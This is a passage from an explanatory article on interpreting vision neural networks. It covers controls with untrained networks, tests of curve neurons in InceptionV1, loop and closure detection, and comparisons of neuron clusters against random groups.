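| Predicting human similarity judgements (*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*) | 35.2% | 43.8% | 33.3% |

The control shows that a neuron can be sensitive to the number of dots without training on photographs. Without this comparison to an untrained network, the first two rows would look like good evidence for a learned sense of number. The control doesn't show that the sensitivity is an illusion.

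Researchers who study autoencoder features also need to check what the autoencoder contributes. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared trained autoencoders with untrained ones on CLIP and DINOv2. Several common measures could not reliably tell them apart, but two new measures could. One compares the features' activity with human labels. The other uses pairs of images that differ in a single property, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped, to check whether the matching features respond to the change.

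Klotz and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries match labels better by chance because they offer more candidates. To correct for this, they subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. The same problem affects a search for a loop neuron. The best match among 10,000 random directions will look more like a loop detector than the best among 100, so the control needs as many candidates as the original search.

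Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features received interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. But the features from random models tended to fire on one or a few particular words or word fragments, and they did not become more abstract in later layers. They may be the counterpart of the colour-dependent neurons in the untrained ResNet-50, which are also easy to describe because they depend on a simple property of the input.

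In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but kept parts of the autoencoder, such as its directions, at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. As in the MNIST experiment, largely random directions could still appear meaningful.

By contrast, *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found no coherent features in three language models with random weights. It searched the models' own dimensions instead of training an autoencoder, and it required each feature to have a single coherent meaning. The result of the random-weights control therefore depends on both the search method and the standard for success, so researchers need to run it with exactly the procedure that produced the original claim.

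To test the "lower left loop" direction, one could apply the formula of Szegedy and colleagues to an untrained network, using the same test images and many random directions. Applying it to the raw pixels, by setting *φ(x) = x*, would also be useful. If rows of looped 2s appeared there as often as in the trained network, they would reflect how similar those images already are, and the label would not be evidence of what the network had learned.

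## Evidence from controlled stimuli: curves, bars and loops

In photographs and handwritten digits, a curve or loop always appears with other things, such as the other strokes of a 2. Someone who draws the test images can change one property at a time. This method has produced some of the best evidence that a neuron detects a shape people can name, in this case a curve.

### Testing a curve neuron

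Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. Their team tested one of these neurons, number 379 in layer 3b (3b:379), in particular detail. The claim that it detects curves has several parts, and a reader can accept some and doubt others. The neuron must fire in response to curves themselves, rather than to something that tends to accompany them. It must fire for curves of many sizes and colours, and it should have no other function. Finally, it should belong to a family of neurons that detect curves at other orientations.

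The team first sampled photographs from the neuron's whole range of activations, not only the highest. The neuron fires in only 11% of cases. Images that activate it strongly contain a clean curve at its preferred orientation. As the activation weakens, the curve is usually too flat, tilted or interrupted. Images that fall just short of making the neuron fire mostly contain straight lines, and the most suppressive images contain curves more than 45° away from the preferred orientation. This gradual decline makes it unlikely that the neuron also responds to something unrelated at moderate activations, which would not have shown up in the top images alone.

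Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, labelled more than 800 images without seeing the neuron's activations, because it is easy to see a pattern in images already sorted by activation. Nearly all the images with high activations showed curves. But strong activations are rare, and when each image is weighted by how strongly the neuron fires, clean and imperfect curves account for only 55% of the neuron's output.

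The team thinks labelling errors explain part of the rest. After looking at so many curves, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages of them and found faint curves hard to judge. When the team traced which inputs had made the neuron fire, they saw subtle curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none. They may be right, but the tracing uses the network's own activations, so it can't independently show whether an image contains a curve. A second person labelling the same images would have been a better check.

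Many of the images that most strongly activate 3b:379 show clocks, so it could be a clock detector. Drawings are the simplest way to rule this out. The team drew plain arcs, and some raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. A clock detector would be unlikely to respond so strongly to a bare arc. Changing the colour or brightness of the arc, or filling in the shape, made little difference, so the neuron does not depend on a particular colour or texture.

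The drawings also varied in orientation and radius. The neuron responded to arcs with a wide range of radii, but only near its preferred orientation. It responded to a wider range of orientations when the arc was tight, as one would expect, because a tighter arc turns through more directions, and a full circle includes all of them.

Tests with corners suggest that 3b:379 detects curves and is not just an edge detector that tolerates some bending. The two are hard to tell apart because an arc with a very large radius is almost a straight line, and the neuron does respond somewhat to straight edges at the right angle. The first stimuli were pairs of straight lines that met at a corner. The neuron responded when either line ran along the preferred curve's direction, and most strongly when the whole corner approximated the curve. When the corners were rounded in steps, the neuron's strongest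 response increased with each step. Rounding a corner shortens its straight parts, so an edge detector should have responded less.

As a photograph rotated away from one neuron's preferred orientation, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the next one in the family started. This would be a strange coincidence if each neuron had learned its own unrelated pattern. The result also supports a claim about the neurons as a group, which no test of 3b:379 alone could do.

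"Detects curves" is still only an approximate description. Barely visible changes to a drawn arc can shift the activation by several standard deviations. The neuron also responds a little more if short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the spokes of a wheel. Nobody knows why. Responding to these lines might help the network recognise wheels or fur, or it might be a side effect of how earlier layers detect edges.

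### Reading and rebuilding the circuit

Geirhos and colleagues showed that a network can process drawings differently from photographs, with the feather neuron whose visualisation was a doughnut as their example. Finding out how 3b:379 works requires looking at its weights.

A later curve neuron gets most of its input from simpler curve and line neurons in earlier layers. Olah and colleagues displayed the weights from one of these earlier curve neurons as a 5 × 5 grid. The positive weights lie along an arc, so the later neuron's activation rises when small curves appear at each point along a larger one. The weights from earlier neurons with the opposite orientation are negative. For later curve neurons with other orientations, the whole arrangement of weights is rotated to match. In the next layer, neurons for circles and spirals take input from the curve neurons, which is evidence that the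 network uses them.

The researchers could interpret these grids of weights only because they already knew what the earlier neurons detect. Their explanation also leaves out many smaller weights that they did not understand.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested whether the algorithm they had read from the weights was enough to detect curves. They set the weights of a new network by hand, without training it, building up from simple neurons to curve detectors. On drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, the handmade neurons responded much as the natural ones do. This shows that the algorithm can detect curves. The natural neurons could still have a second function, to which the smaller weights could contribute, because a comparison on drawn curves doesn't test what else those neurons respond to in photographs.

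The team found similar curve neurons in AlexNet and two other convolutional networks, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

### Curves that no single neuron detects

InceptionV1 has curve neurons in layer 3b, but at a few orientations, no neuron in that layer responds strongly to a curve. The layer also has "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations. Someone who tested the neurons one by one could conclude that the network barely detects curves at the orientations where no neuron responds strongly.

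In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked for the missing orientations with a sparse autoencoder that had eight times as many features as there were neurons in the part of the layer it was trained on. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to drawn arcs at orientations that had been missing. The network therefore represented these curves as combinations of neurons, and this is one of the clearest cases of a real feature that a neuron-by-neuron search would miss.

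Gorton also examined a double curve neuron, 3b:359. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each of the two curves and one that still responded to both. The third might be a real feature or a failure to separate the first two. Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty increased, the double feature became weaker and the two single ones became stronger. This suggests that the autoencoder had failed to separate the two curves, but it isn't conclusive, because the penalty also affects which features an autoencoder learns.

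The new features have passed fewer tests than 3b:379. Gorton tested them with drawn arcs, synthetic images and photographs from ten levels of activation, and presented the results as examples rather than a systematic survey. The autoencoder also covered only one of the layer's parallel branches. Gorton later found that many features are spread across branches, although curve features are among the most concentrated.

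### Bars

For bars, the standard measurement is *orientation tuning*. The researcher shows the neuron a bar at a series of angles and plots its activation against the angle. Suppose a neuron has positive weights in an upright strip of width *W* and length *L*, and a thin line of length *L* passes through the centre. If the line tilts by an angle *θ*, the length that stays inside the strip is

*W / sin θ*

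until the line is so nearly upright that all of it fits. The activation falls to half when sin *θ* = 2*W*/*L*. This happens at about 24° for a strip five times as long as it is wide, and at about 12° for one ten times as long. Negative weights beside the strip make the tuning narrower still.

A peak in this curve is weak evidence on its own. Even a neuron with random weights responds most at some angle, so the peak has to be sharper than those of neurons in an untrained network. An edge detector, which responds to a boundary between dark and bright, can also have a sharp peak at the same angle as a bar detector.

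To separate the two, one has to change the stimulus as well as its angle. In the simplest case, a bar neuron has weights of (−1, 2, −1) across its strip and an edge neuron has (−1, 0, 1). The table gives the highest activation of each, per pixel of length, as an upright stimulus slides past:

| Stimulus | Bar neuron | Edge neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Thin bright line | 2 | 1 |
| Edge, dark on the left and bright on the right | 1 | 1 |
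| Edge, bright on the left and dark on the right | 1 | 0 |
| Thin dark line | 1 | 1 |
| Evenly bright area | 0 | 0 |

The bar neuron and the edge neuron both respond to a bright line and to at least one edge, so neither response tells them apart. Unlike the edge neuron, the bar neuron responds twice as strongly to a thin line as to an edge, and it responds equally to both edges. Turning one edge by 180° produces the other, so rotating an edge through a full circle produces two equal response peaks in the bar neuron and one in the edge neuron. Rotating a bar can't reveal this difference, because a bar looks the same after half a turn.

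The next check is to move the bar sideways, which stops a fully connected neuron whose template is fixed in one place from responding. A convolutional neuron keeps responding, but the network's design guarantees this for every neuron, so the response isn't evidence of anything the network learned.

A fully connected neuron can't reliably detect a bar in several positions just by having a strip of positive weights at each one. Suppose it has weights of 1 on two separate columns of five pixels each and fires when the weighted sum exceeds 4.5. It fires for a complete bar in either column, but also for three pixels in one column and two in the other, because these also add up to 5. To avoid this error, the network needs one neuron for each column and another in the next layer that fires if either of them does. In such a network, the evidence for a general bar detector would come from the group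 of neurons that covers the positions, much as the curve neurons together cover the orientations.

A network trained to tell upright bars from horizontal ones may not use their orientation. *Teaching deep networks to see shape* describes experiments with simple images of rectangles and of the letters L and T. When colour or texture also separated the classes, the networks tended to use those instead of shape. The researchers therefore retrained the networks on plain grey shapes, so that only shape distinguished the classes. Tests of single neurons need the same precaution. If all the upright bars are brighter or longer than the horizontal ones, a brightness detector will appear to be tuned to orientation.

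### From a ring to a loop

For loops, drawings are useful even before there is a network to test, because they show how far a simple detector falls short. Take the ring neuron from earlier, with its eight weights of 1 and its threshold of 7.5, but without the negative weight at the centre:

| Picture | Weighted sum | Fires |
|---|---|---|
| The ring | 8 | Yes |
| The ring with one pixel missing | 7 | No |
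| A filled 3 × 3 block | 8 | Yes |
| An image with every pixel lit | 8 | Yes |
| The ring moved one pixel to the right | 4 | No |
| A 5 × 5 ring around the same centre | 0 | No |

On the first two pictures alone, this would look like a perfect loop detector. Restoring the negative weight corrects the response to the block and the fully lit image, and using a convolutional layer corrects the response to the shifted ring. But the larger ring would need its own template, as would every other shape of loop. A grid of just 7 × 7 points contains 487,150,371 different closed loops that follow the grid lines without crossing themselves.

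Adding up local clues doesn't work either. Draw three long horizontal strokes, one above another. At each end, join either the upper two or the lower two with a short upright stroke:

| Joined at the left end | Joined at the right end | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Upper two | Upper two | A closed loop and a loose stroke |
| Lower two | Lower two | A closed loop and a loose stroke |
| Upper two | Lower two | One winding stroke with no loop |
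| Lower two | Upper two | One winding stroke with no loop |

Now suppose a detector examines the picture through small windows, gives each window a score and adds up the scores. No window is wide enough to contain both ends. Let *Lᵤ* and *Lₗ* be the total score from the left end when the upper or lower pair is joined there, *Rᵤ* and *Rₗ* the same for the right end, and *M* the score from the middle, which never changes. The two pictures with a loop then have a combined score of

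*(Lᵤ + Rᵤ + M) + (Lₗ + Rₗ + M)*

and the two without a loop have

*(Lᵤ + Rₗ + M) + (Lₗ + Rᵤ + M)*

These totals are equal, so the detector can't score both pictures with a loop above its threshold and the other two below it, whatever it computes inside each window. A weighted sum of pixels is the special case in which each window is one pixel wide.

Minsky and Papert's result on connectedness rests on an argument of this kind. The hole counter described earlier also fails on these pictures. It computes the number of pieces minus the number of holes, which is 2 − 1 = 1 for the pictures with a loop and 1 − 0 = 1 for those without.

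A network with more layers can solve the problem by flooding the background. Start by marking the pixels at the border of the image, and in each layer spread the marks to neighbouring pixels that have no ink. If *m* is 1 for marked pixels and 0 for others, one step is

*new m = clip(m + the m of the four neighbours − 5 × ink)*

where *clip* limits the result to between 0 and 1. A convolutional layer can compute this with two ReLUs, since clip(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1). If the figure has a gap, the marks eventually get in. If it's closed, some pixels inside remain without ink or marks, and a final neuron can count them.

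If the smallest ring sits in the middle of a 5 × 5 image and has a gap in one side, the marks reach the centre in two steps. A long winding corridor takes many more. A network with a fixed number of layers could therefore handle ordinary digits correctly but still classify an open spiral as a loop, so a test of a supposed loop detector should include large and winding figures as well as small circles.

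### Telling closed outlines from open ones

In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on this task. Each image contained a main outline of three to nine straight segments, which was closed in one class and open in the other. Several shorter distractors of one or two segments each surrounded it. The network reached 99.95% accuracy. People who had to choose which of two images contained the closed outline were right 88.39% of the time.

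The researchers then tested the network on 15 new kinds of image without further training. It still did well with curved outlines up to a certain size, with more segments than before and with no distractors. Accuracy fell moderately for large outlines and almost to chance for some changes unrelated to closure, such as different line widths and colours. People were right 90.52% of the time with white lines in place of black ones.

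So the network had not learned a rule about closure that works for any line. But the failures don't show that it ignored closure in the original images. A change in line width could disrupt the early layers that detect lines, leaving later layers with poor information about a property they can otherwise recognise. Funke and colleagues similarly point out that a system can fail a test despite having the underlying ability.

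They also tested whether the original task required a network to follow the outline. They trained BagNet-33, a modified ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from separate windows of 33 × 33 pixels, and it reached close to 90% accuracy. Heatmaps of its evidence showed that it relied on short segments with a free end. These almost always belonged to an open main outline, because every segment of a distractor was at least 32 pixels long. The design therefore contained an unintended correlation that a model could exploit, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) call a shortcut in *Mitigating data bias and ensuring reliable evaluation of AI models*.

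The three-stroke argument applies to BagNet. If the strokes are long enough that no window contains both ends, BagNet can classify at most three of the four pictures correctly, so these pictures would have been a stricter test than the original images.

When the distractors included short segments, BagNet failed but the ResNet still did well, so the ResNet apparently did not depend much on the same shortcut. It might have followed the outline or used some other, unidentified local clue. The experiment tested the output of a network trained specifically for the task, so it doesn't show that ordinary image classifiers contain a loop neuron.

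Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, used better-controlled images to study a related ability, joining separate pieces into a line. Each image had 256 small striped patches. In half of the images, 12 of the patches lined up along a path. Each of these images had a match with patches in the same places, but with those 12 pointing in random directions, so the patches' positions and spacing couldn't reveal which image contained the line.

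A simple classifier trained on the activations of an untrained AlexNet told the images apart with at most 60% accuracy. With an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, accuracy reached 68% at the best layer, and further training on the task raised this to 94.3%. The researchers then shifted the 12 patches sideways by up to eight pixels. The patches stayed close together at similar angles but no longer formed a smooth line, and accuracy fell nearly to chance. The network was therefore using the alignment of the patches, not just detecting neighbours with similar angles.

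This ability would help a network follow an outline all the way round, but the task only required it to find a path, whether or not the path closed. Fine-tuning shows only that a convolutional network can learn the task, so AlexNet's 68% before the extra training is the better guide to what a classifier learns from photographs.

### Two meanings of closure

Psychologists use "closure" differently, to mean the tendency to see a complete figure when parts of its outline are missing. In *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, Mozer (2019) reported this effect in a convolutional classifier after finding that the network's internal activations were similar for a complete figure and for fragments arranged to suggest it.

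A neuron with a strong closure effect, meaning that it fills in missing parts of a figure, would be a poor detector of closed loops because it would respond to a broken ring much as it does to a whole one. Gradually opening a gap in a circle can distinguish the two kinds of neuron, and also a third kind that only adds up ink along the circle. If a neuron adds up ink, its weighted sum falls in proportion to the gap, by 10% when a tenth of the circle is missing. If it fills in missing parts, its activation stays high until the gap is large. If it detects whether the figure is closed, its activation drops as soon as the gap appears and hardly changes after that. Testing only a full circle and a half circle would give similar results for all three.

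Evidence for the psychological effect is mixed. *Finding Closure* (2024) tested nine convolutional networks with two measures and two kinds of picture. With line segments, seven networks showed the effect by the first measure and eight by the second. With Kanizsa figures, in which notched discs suggest the corners of a shape that isn't drawn, six networks showed it by the first measure and five by the second, and the effect was small in all six. AlexNet and ResNet-50 showed a strong effect by one measure but not by the other. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (Arnold and Gröbner, 2026) still describes the degree of closure in vision models as actively debated.

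Some of the recent positive results come from masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches of a picture. In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) displayed the activations of part of such a model as colours. A triangle appeared between the three discs of a Kanizsa figure when their notches lined up, but not when the discs were badly aligned. Training these models further as ordinary classifiers made them considerably worse on a separate test of sensitivity to a picture's overall arrangement, so results from masked autoencoders may not apply to image classifiers.

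Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, rotated five distant segments of an outline while leaving everything near a hidden segment the same. The model's reconstruction of the hidden segment changed in contrast and shape, so it depended on more than the two neighbouring segments. They also cut up to 12 extra openings in an outline. The model still filled in the hidden part, and the examples showed no simple decline as the number of openings grew.

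If the model had been using closure, the first opening should have mattered most, because it broke the closed outline. The researchers say that the experiment does not isolate closure, because each opening also removes part of the line and changes the spacing of what remains. *I Walk the Line (2026)* uses blobs, whose outlines are closed, to test whether vision transformers represent continuous outlines. It repeats its main results with open curves, so what the transformers represent in those experiments can't depend on the outline being closed.

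### Closed curves in current models

In *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts*, Wang and Varma (2025) gave eight vision models a test designed for people without formal schooling. Each question has six pictures, five of which share a property that the sixth lacks. A model's answer was the picture whose activations in the last hidden layer were least similar to the others. DINOv2 scored highest, with 48.9% correct over 43 concepts, compared with 16.7% by chance and 37.7% for children aged three to six. Only four of the concepts are topological, too few to establish whether a model represents closure. A correct answer shows only that the odd picture's activations differ, possibly because of something other than the intended property.

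*TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) ran a similar test on seven models that answer questions about images. The models had to sort small black-and-white images into three classes by properties such as connectedness and the number of holes. The easiest images measured 29 × 29 pixels, about the size of an MNIST digit. The best score was 33.3%, which a model could get by always giving the same valid answer. Each model's mix of answers was nearly the same for all three classes. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones have since replaced them.

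*CurveBench* (Mohseni, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on images of hand-drawn closed curves that never touch, some of them inside others. The model had to report exactly which regions lay inside which. Two nested circles and two circles side by side have different answers, so counting the curves isn't enough. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 71.1% of attempts with simple images and 28.7% with harder ones, which included mazes and dense groups of curves. Training a smaller model on the task raised its score from 21.7% to 31.7% on the simple images but by only 1.1 percentage points on the hard ones.

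The models may struggle with mazes because they can follow an outline only for a limited distance, like the flooding network that runs out of layers. They could equally be making errors in describing a complicated picture in words. Every curve in the benchmark is closed, so the scores also don't measure how well the models would notice a gap.

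## Evidence from comparing neuron groups with random groups

Tests of single neurons can miss a feature that a network spreads across many neurons, like some of InceptionV1's curve features, so researchers also look for groups of neurons that perform a function together. But a clustering algorithm always returns groups, even for a network with random weights. Researchers therefore compare each group with same-sized random sets of neurons from the same layer.

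### Ways to form a group

One method uses the strength of the connections between neurons. It treats the network as a set of points joined by lines, where the strength of a line is the size of the weight between two neurons, whatever its sign. An algorithm called spectral clustering then looks for groups with strong connections inside them and weak connections between them. It approximately minimises the *normalised cut*:

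*n-cut = ½ Σ (strength of the lines leaving a group / total strength of its neurons' lines)*

Suppose a network consists of two pairs of neurons, with a connection of strength 3 inside each pair and one connection of strength 1 between the pairs. The connection inside a pair counts once for each of its neurons, so each pair has a total of 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, and the n-cut is ½(1/7 + 1/7), or about 0.14. If the connections inside the pairs also had strength 1, the n-cut would be about 0.33. Neurons in the same layer usually have no direct connection, so two of them end up in one group if they connect strongly to the same neurons in the layers before and after.

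A low n-cut may arise because a few large weights happen to fall within groups rather than between them. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Trained networks typically divide into groups more cleanly than networks with random starting weights, and often more cleanly than their own shuffled copies, according to Filan's summary of the results in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024).

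*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) describes another control, in which networks were trained on random data that they could not learn to classify. Training did not make these networks easier to divide into groups, even after 1,000 passes through the data. Pruning, which deletes weak connections, made them easier to divide only because it left fewer connections. So the extra structure in ordinary networks probably has something to do with learning a task, but none of these measurements shows what any group does.

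A second method groups neurons whose activations rise and fall together across many images. In convolutional networks, researchers can also find neurons that respond most strongly to many of the same images, then compare their activation maps to see whether they fire in the same parts of those images. This comparison separates a neuron for cars from a neuron for roads, which often fire on the same photographs but in different places. It can't separate a neuron for the curve of a tyre from one for its black rubber, because both fire in the same place.

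### Correlation maps of digit neurons

Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, grouped neurons by their correlations with the network's inputs and outputs. The network classified MNIST digits that Watanabe had trimmed at the margins and shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, and it trained on 500 images of each digit. The correlation between a pixel and a hidden neuron is

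*r = Σ(x − x̄)(o − ō) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(o − ō)²)*

where *x* is the brightness of the pixel in one image, *o* is the neuron's activation for that image, *x̄* and *ō* are their averages, and the sums run over all the images. The 196 correlations form a picture when laid out in a grid. The same formula gives the neuron's correlation with each of the ten outputs, so every neuron has a list of 206 numbers.

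Watanabe treats two neurons with exactly opposite lists as having the same role, since one is high whenever the other is low. Before clustering, an algorithm repeatedly picks a neuron at random and flips every sign in its list if the list points away from the others overall. This keeps opposite neurons from cancelling out when the method averages their lists, but it also means a neuron that fires for loops can end up in the same cluster as one that fires for everything except loops.

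The clustering itself uses Ward's method. Each neuron starts as its own cluster, and each step merges the two clusters *A* and *B* with the lowest cost:

*cost = |A||B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖mean of A − mean of B‖²*

where *|A|* is the number of neurons in *A*. At a distance of *d*, merging two single neurons costs *d*²/2, while merging two clusters of ten costs 5*d*². The merges form a tree, which a researcher can cut at any level to get more or fewer clusters. Watanabe displayed the results for 4, 8 and 16 clusters, using the average list of each cluster's neurons to describe its role.

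Some clusters seem easy to interpret. Cluster 4 has a 0-shaped region in its map and correlates more with the output for 0 than with the other outputs. Cluster 1 combines a 6-shaped region with a 7-shaped region of the opposite kind, and correlates positively with the output for 6 and negatively with the output for 7.

Cluster 8 is harder to interpret because its map has the shape of a 9, but it mainly helps to recognise 2s. Someone who had only the map would call it a detector of 9s. Cluster 2, the larger cluster that contains it, may explain the mismatch. Cluster 2 correlates negatively with a 9-shaped region and with the outputs for 0, 4 and 9, and positively with the outputs for 2 and 6. If Cluster 8 has the same signs, the 9 in its map would show where ink silences its neurons. They would fire when that ink is missing, which is evidence for a 2.

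Cluster 17, which is part of Cluster 8, depends mainly on two separate regions, the upper part of the image and the lower right. Its correlations with all ten outputs are below 0.2 in absolute value. The cluster can look like noise because its map is scattered and it seems to do little for any digit.

However, even a perfect loop detector would have fairly low correlations with the outputs. Suppose all ten digits are equally common, only 0, 6, 8 and 9 have loops, and the network always outputs 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest. A neuron that fires exactly when there is a loop has a correlation of 0.41 with each of the four looped digits and −0.27 with each of the other six. If the neuron is noisy and its activation has a correlation of only 0.48 with the presence of a loop, all ten correlations are weaker than 0.2.

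A property that varies within every digit can be uncorrelated with the outputs. For example, some people's handwriting leans to the right, and a neuron that measures this lean could help later neurons correct for it. If people lean all their digits equally, the neuron's activation doesn't indicate which digit is present. Its map would also have separate regions, because a right-leaning stroke has more ink at the upper right and lower left than an upright one. Cluster 17 may not represent a property like this, but its weak correlations and scattered map don't rule it out.

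The two regions may also come from averaging. If half the neurons in a cluster have a correlation of 0.6 with the upper region and the other half with the lower right, the average map shows 0.3 in both places, although no neuron depends on both. Cutting the tree at a lower level, or looking at each neuron's map, would reveal this.

Averaging could hide a cluster's effect on the outputs too. Of the 206 numbers that describe each neuron, 196 concern pixels and only ten concern outputs, so Ward's method will usually group neurons with similar maps even if they correlate with different digits. Those correlations can then cancel in the average. In *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022), Lange, Rolnick and Kording found little agreement between groups based on how neurons respond to inputs and groups based on how they affect outputs, so a single cluster may describe both poorly.

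### Why correlation maps look like digits

A correlation map tends to make a neuron look as if it detects a shape, because the shape is already in the data. If a neuron responds to 6s for any reason, its activation will correlate with every pixel that 6s tend to cover, including pixels to which it gives no weight.

The smallest ring, eight lit pixels around a dark centre, provides an example. Suppose a dataset of 3 × 3 images contains equal numbers of three figures: this ring, a vertical bar that fills the middle column and a horizontal bar that fills the middle row. A neuron has a weight of 1 on the top left pixel and 0 on all the others, so it fires only for the ring. These are its weights and its correlations with the nine pixels:

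| | Weights | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 1 |
| Middle row | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, −1, 0.5 |
| Bottom row | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 1 |

For example, the neuron fires only for the ring, while the pixel in the middle of the top row is lit in both the ring and the vertical bar, so their correlation is 0.5. The centre pixel is lit in both bars but not in the ring, so its correlation with the neuron is −1.

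The neuron responds to ink in the top left corner. It fires for a single dot there, and it still fires for a ring if any of the ring's other seven pixels is missing. It distinguishes rings from the other figures in this dataset only because no other figure has ink in that corner. Its map nevertheless looks like that of a loop detector, with a ring of positive values around a negative centre.

The same thing happens with real digits. Before the formula divides by the spread of each pixel and of the neuron, its value at one pixel is proportional to

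*Σ(o − ō)x*

so the whole map is a weighted sum of the images in the dataset. Images on which the neuron is more active than average have positive weights, and the rest have negative weights. A sum of digits looks like strokes and loops, even if the neuron's own weights are random. Apart from scaling, this map is the same as the pattern that Haufe and colleagues distinguish from a filter.

Two neurons that fire equally on every image in the dataset also have identical maps, even if they compute their activations in different ways. Telling a loop detector from a neuron that adds up a few pixels requires looking at the weights or using images in which the loop and those pixels don't occur together.

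Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, built a dataset that partly separates such cues. They squeezed two randomly chosen MNIST digits to half their width, placed them side by side, and trained fully connected networks to output the last digit of their sum. They clustered the first-layer neurons and drew correlation maps like Watanabe's. Almost all the clusters depended mainly on one half of the image, a pattern that was much less clear in random groups of the same size.

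These maps are better evidence of where the neurons get their input than maps from ordinary digits. The two digits are independent, so a neuron that uses only the left digit has no correlation with pixels on the right, except by chance. Within each half, however, pixels are still correlated with each other, so a neuron that adds up a few of them can have a map that looks like a whole digit.

A random group usually contains some neurons for the left digit and some for the right, so its average map covers both digits. The clearer maps of the real clusters show that the algorithm put similar neurons together, but not that the neurons in a cluster work together on a particular stroke.

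### Importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues' main experiments used classifiers of handwritten digits and photographs. The photograph classifiers were convolutional networks of two common designs, VGG and ResNet, trained on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The researchers clustered neurons by weights or by correlated activity, working on either the whole network at once or one layer at a time. If a cluster covered several layers, they treated its neurons in each layer as a separate group. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

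They measured a group's *importance* by ablation: they set the weights into or out of its neurons to zero and recorded how much accuracy the network lost on test images. *Coherence* is the degree to which the neurons in a group respond to the same thing, and they measured it in three ways:

- The visualisation score is the total size of the group's activations on a synthetic image made to excite all its neurons at once. A high score suggests that the neurons respond to related things.
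- The class range is the difference between the classes that lose the most and the least accuracy when the group is removed. A wide range suggests that the group serves particular classes.
- The third measure is how strongly the network assigns the synthetic image to a single class.

Coherence in this sense doesn't depend on whether pixels are adjacent. If twenty neurons all sum the same ten scattered pixels, one image will activate all twenty, so the group will be highly coherent.

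For each measure, Hod and colleagues ranked the real group among its 19 random counterparts and converted the rank to a number *p*, from 0.025 for first place to 0.975 for last. They then averaged −ln *p* over all the groups in a network and called the result the Fisher statistic. If the real groups were no different from random ones, the statistic would be about 0.98. First place contributes 3.69 and last place 0.03, so the statistic mainly reflects how many groups rank near the top. If half the groups came first and half came last, the statistic would be 1.86, even though their average rank would be no better than chance.

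The table gives the range of the statistic over the four ways of clustering:

| Network | Importance | Class range | Visualisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.46–2.13 | 0.91–1.03 | 1.21–1.36 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.10–1.73 | 0.70–0.94 | 1.02–1.10 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.15–1.56 | 0.97–2.12 | 1.00–2.67 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.66–2.54 | 0.49–0.70 | 1.72–1.90 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | | | 1.87–2.23 |
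| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.29–1.42 | 0.92–1.13 | |

Importance was significantly higher than chance in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and clustering method, after a correction for the number of tests. But this doesn't mean that a typical group was important. To check, the researchers also averaged

*2x / (x + μ)*

over the groups, where *x* is the accuracy lost by removing the real group and *μ* is the average loss for its random counterparts. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.2 means that the real group cost 1.5 times as much accuracy. The average was above 1 in only seven of the 20 combinations. In the CIFAR-10 network clustered by weights all at once, it was 0.68, although the Fisher statistic was 1.50. The clustering had found a few unusually important groups and many that mattered less than random ones.

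The visualisation score was significantly higher than chance in 15 of 20 combinations, but in none of the four that used the small convolutional network trained on MNIST. In the fully connected MNIST networks, the difference was significant but small: synthetic images activated the real groups at most about 5% more than the random ones. The difference was largest in the CIFAR-10 network when neurons were clustered by activity, one layer at a time. The average score there was 1.38, which corresponds to activations more than twice as strong as those of the random groups.

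That large difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because neurons that tend to be active together on photographs will probably be active together on a synthetic image too. This gives groups based on correlated activity an advantage on the test. The test is fairer for groups based on weights, since they are formed without using any images. In the same CIFAR-10 network, the weight-based groups had Fisher statistics of 1.46 and 1.00, compared with 2.34 and 2.67 for the activity-based groups.

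The score also doesn't depend on the sign of a neuron's activation before ReLU, so strong suppression counts as much as strong excitation. A group containing detectors for both closed and open figures could therefore score highly, because a closed figure would excite the closed-figure detectors and suppress the open-figure ones.

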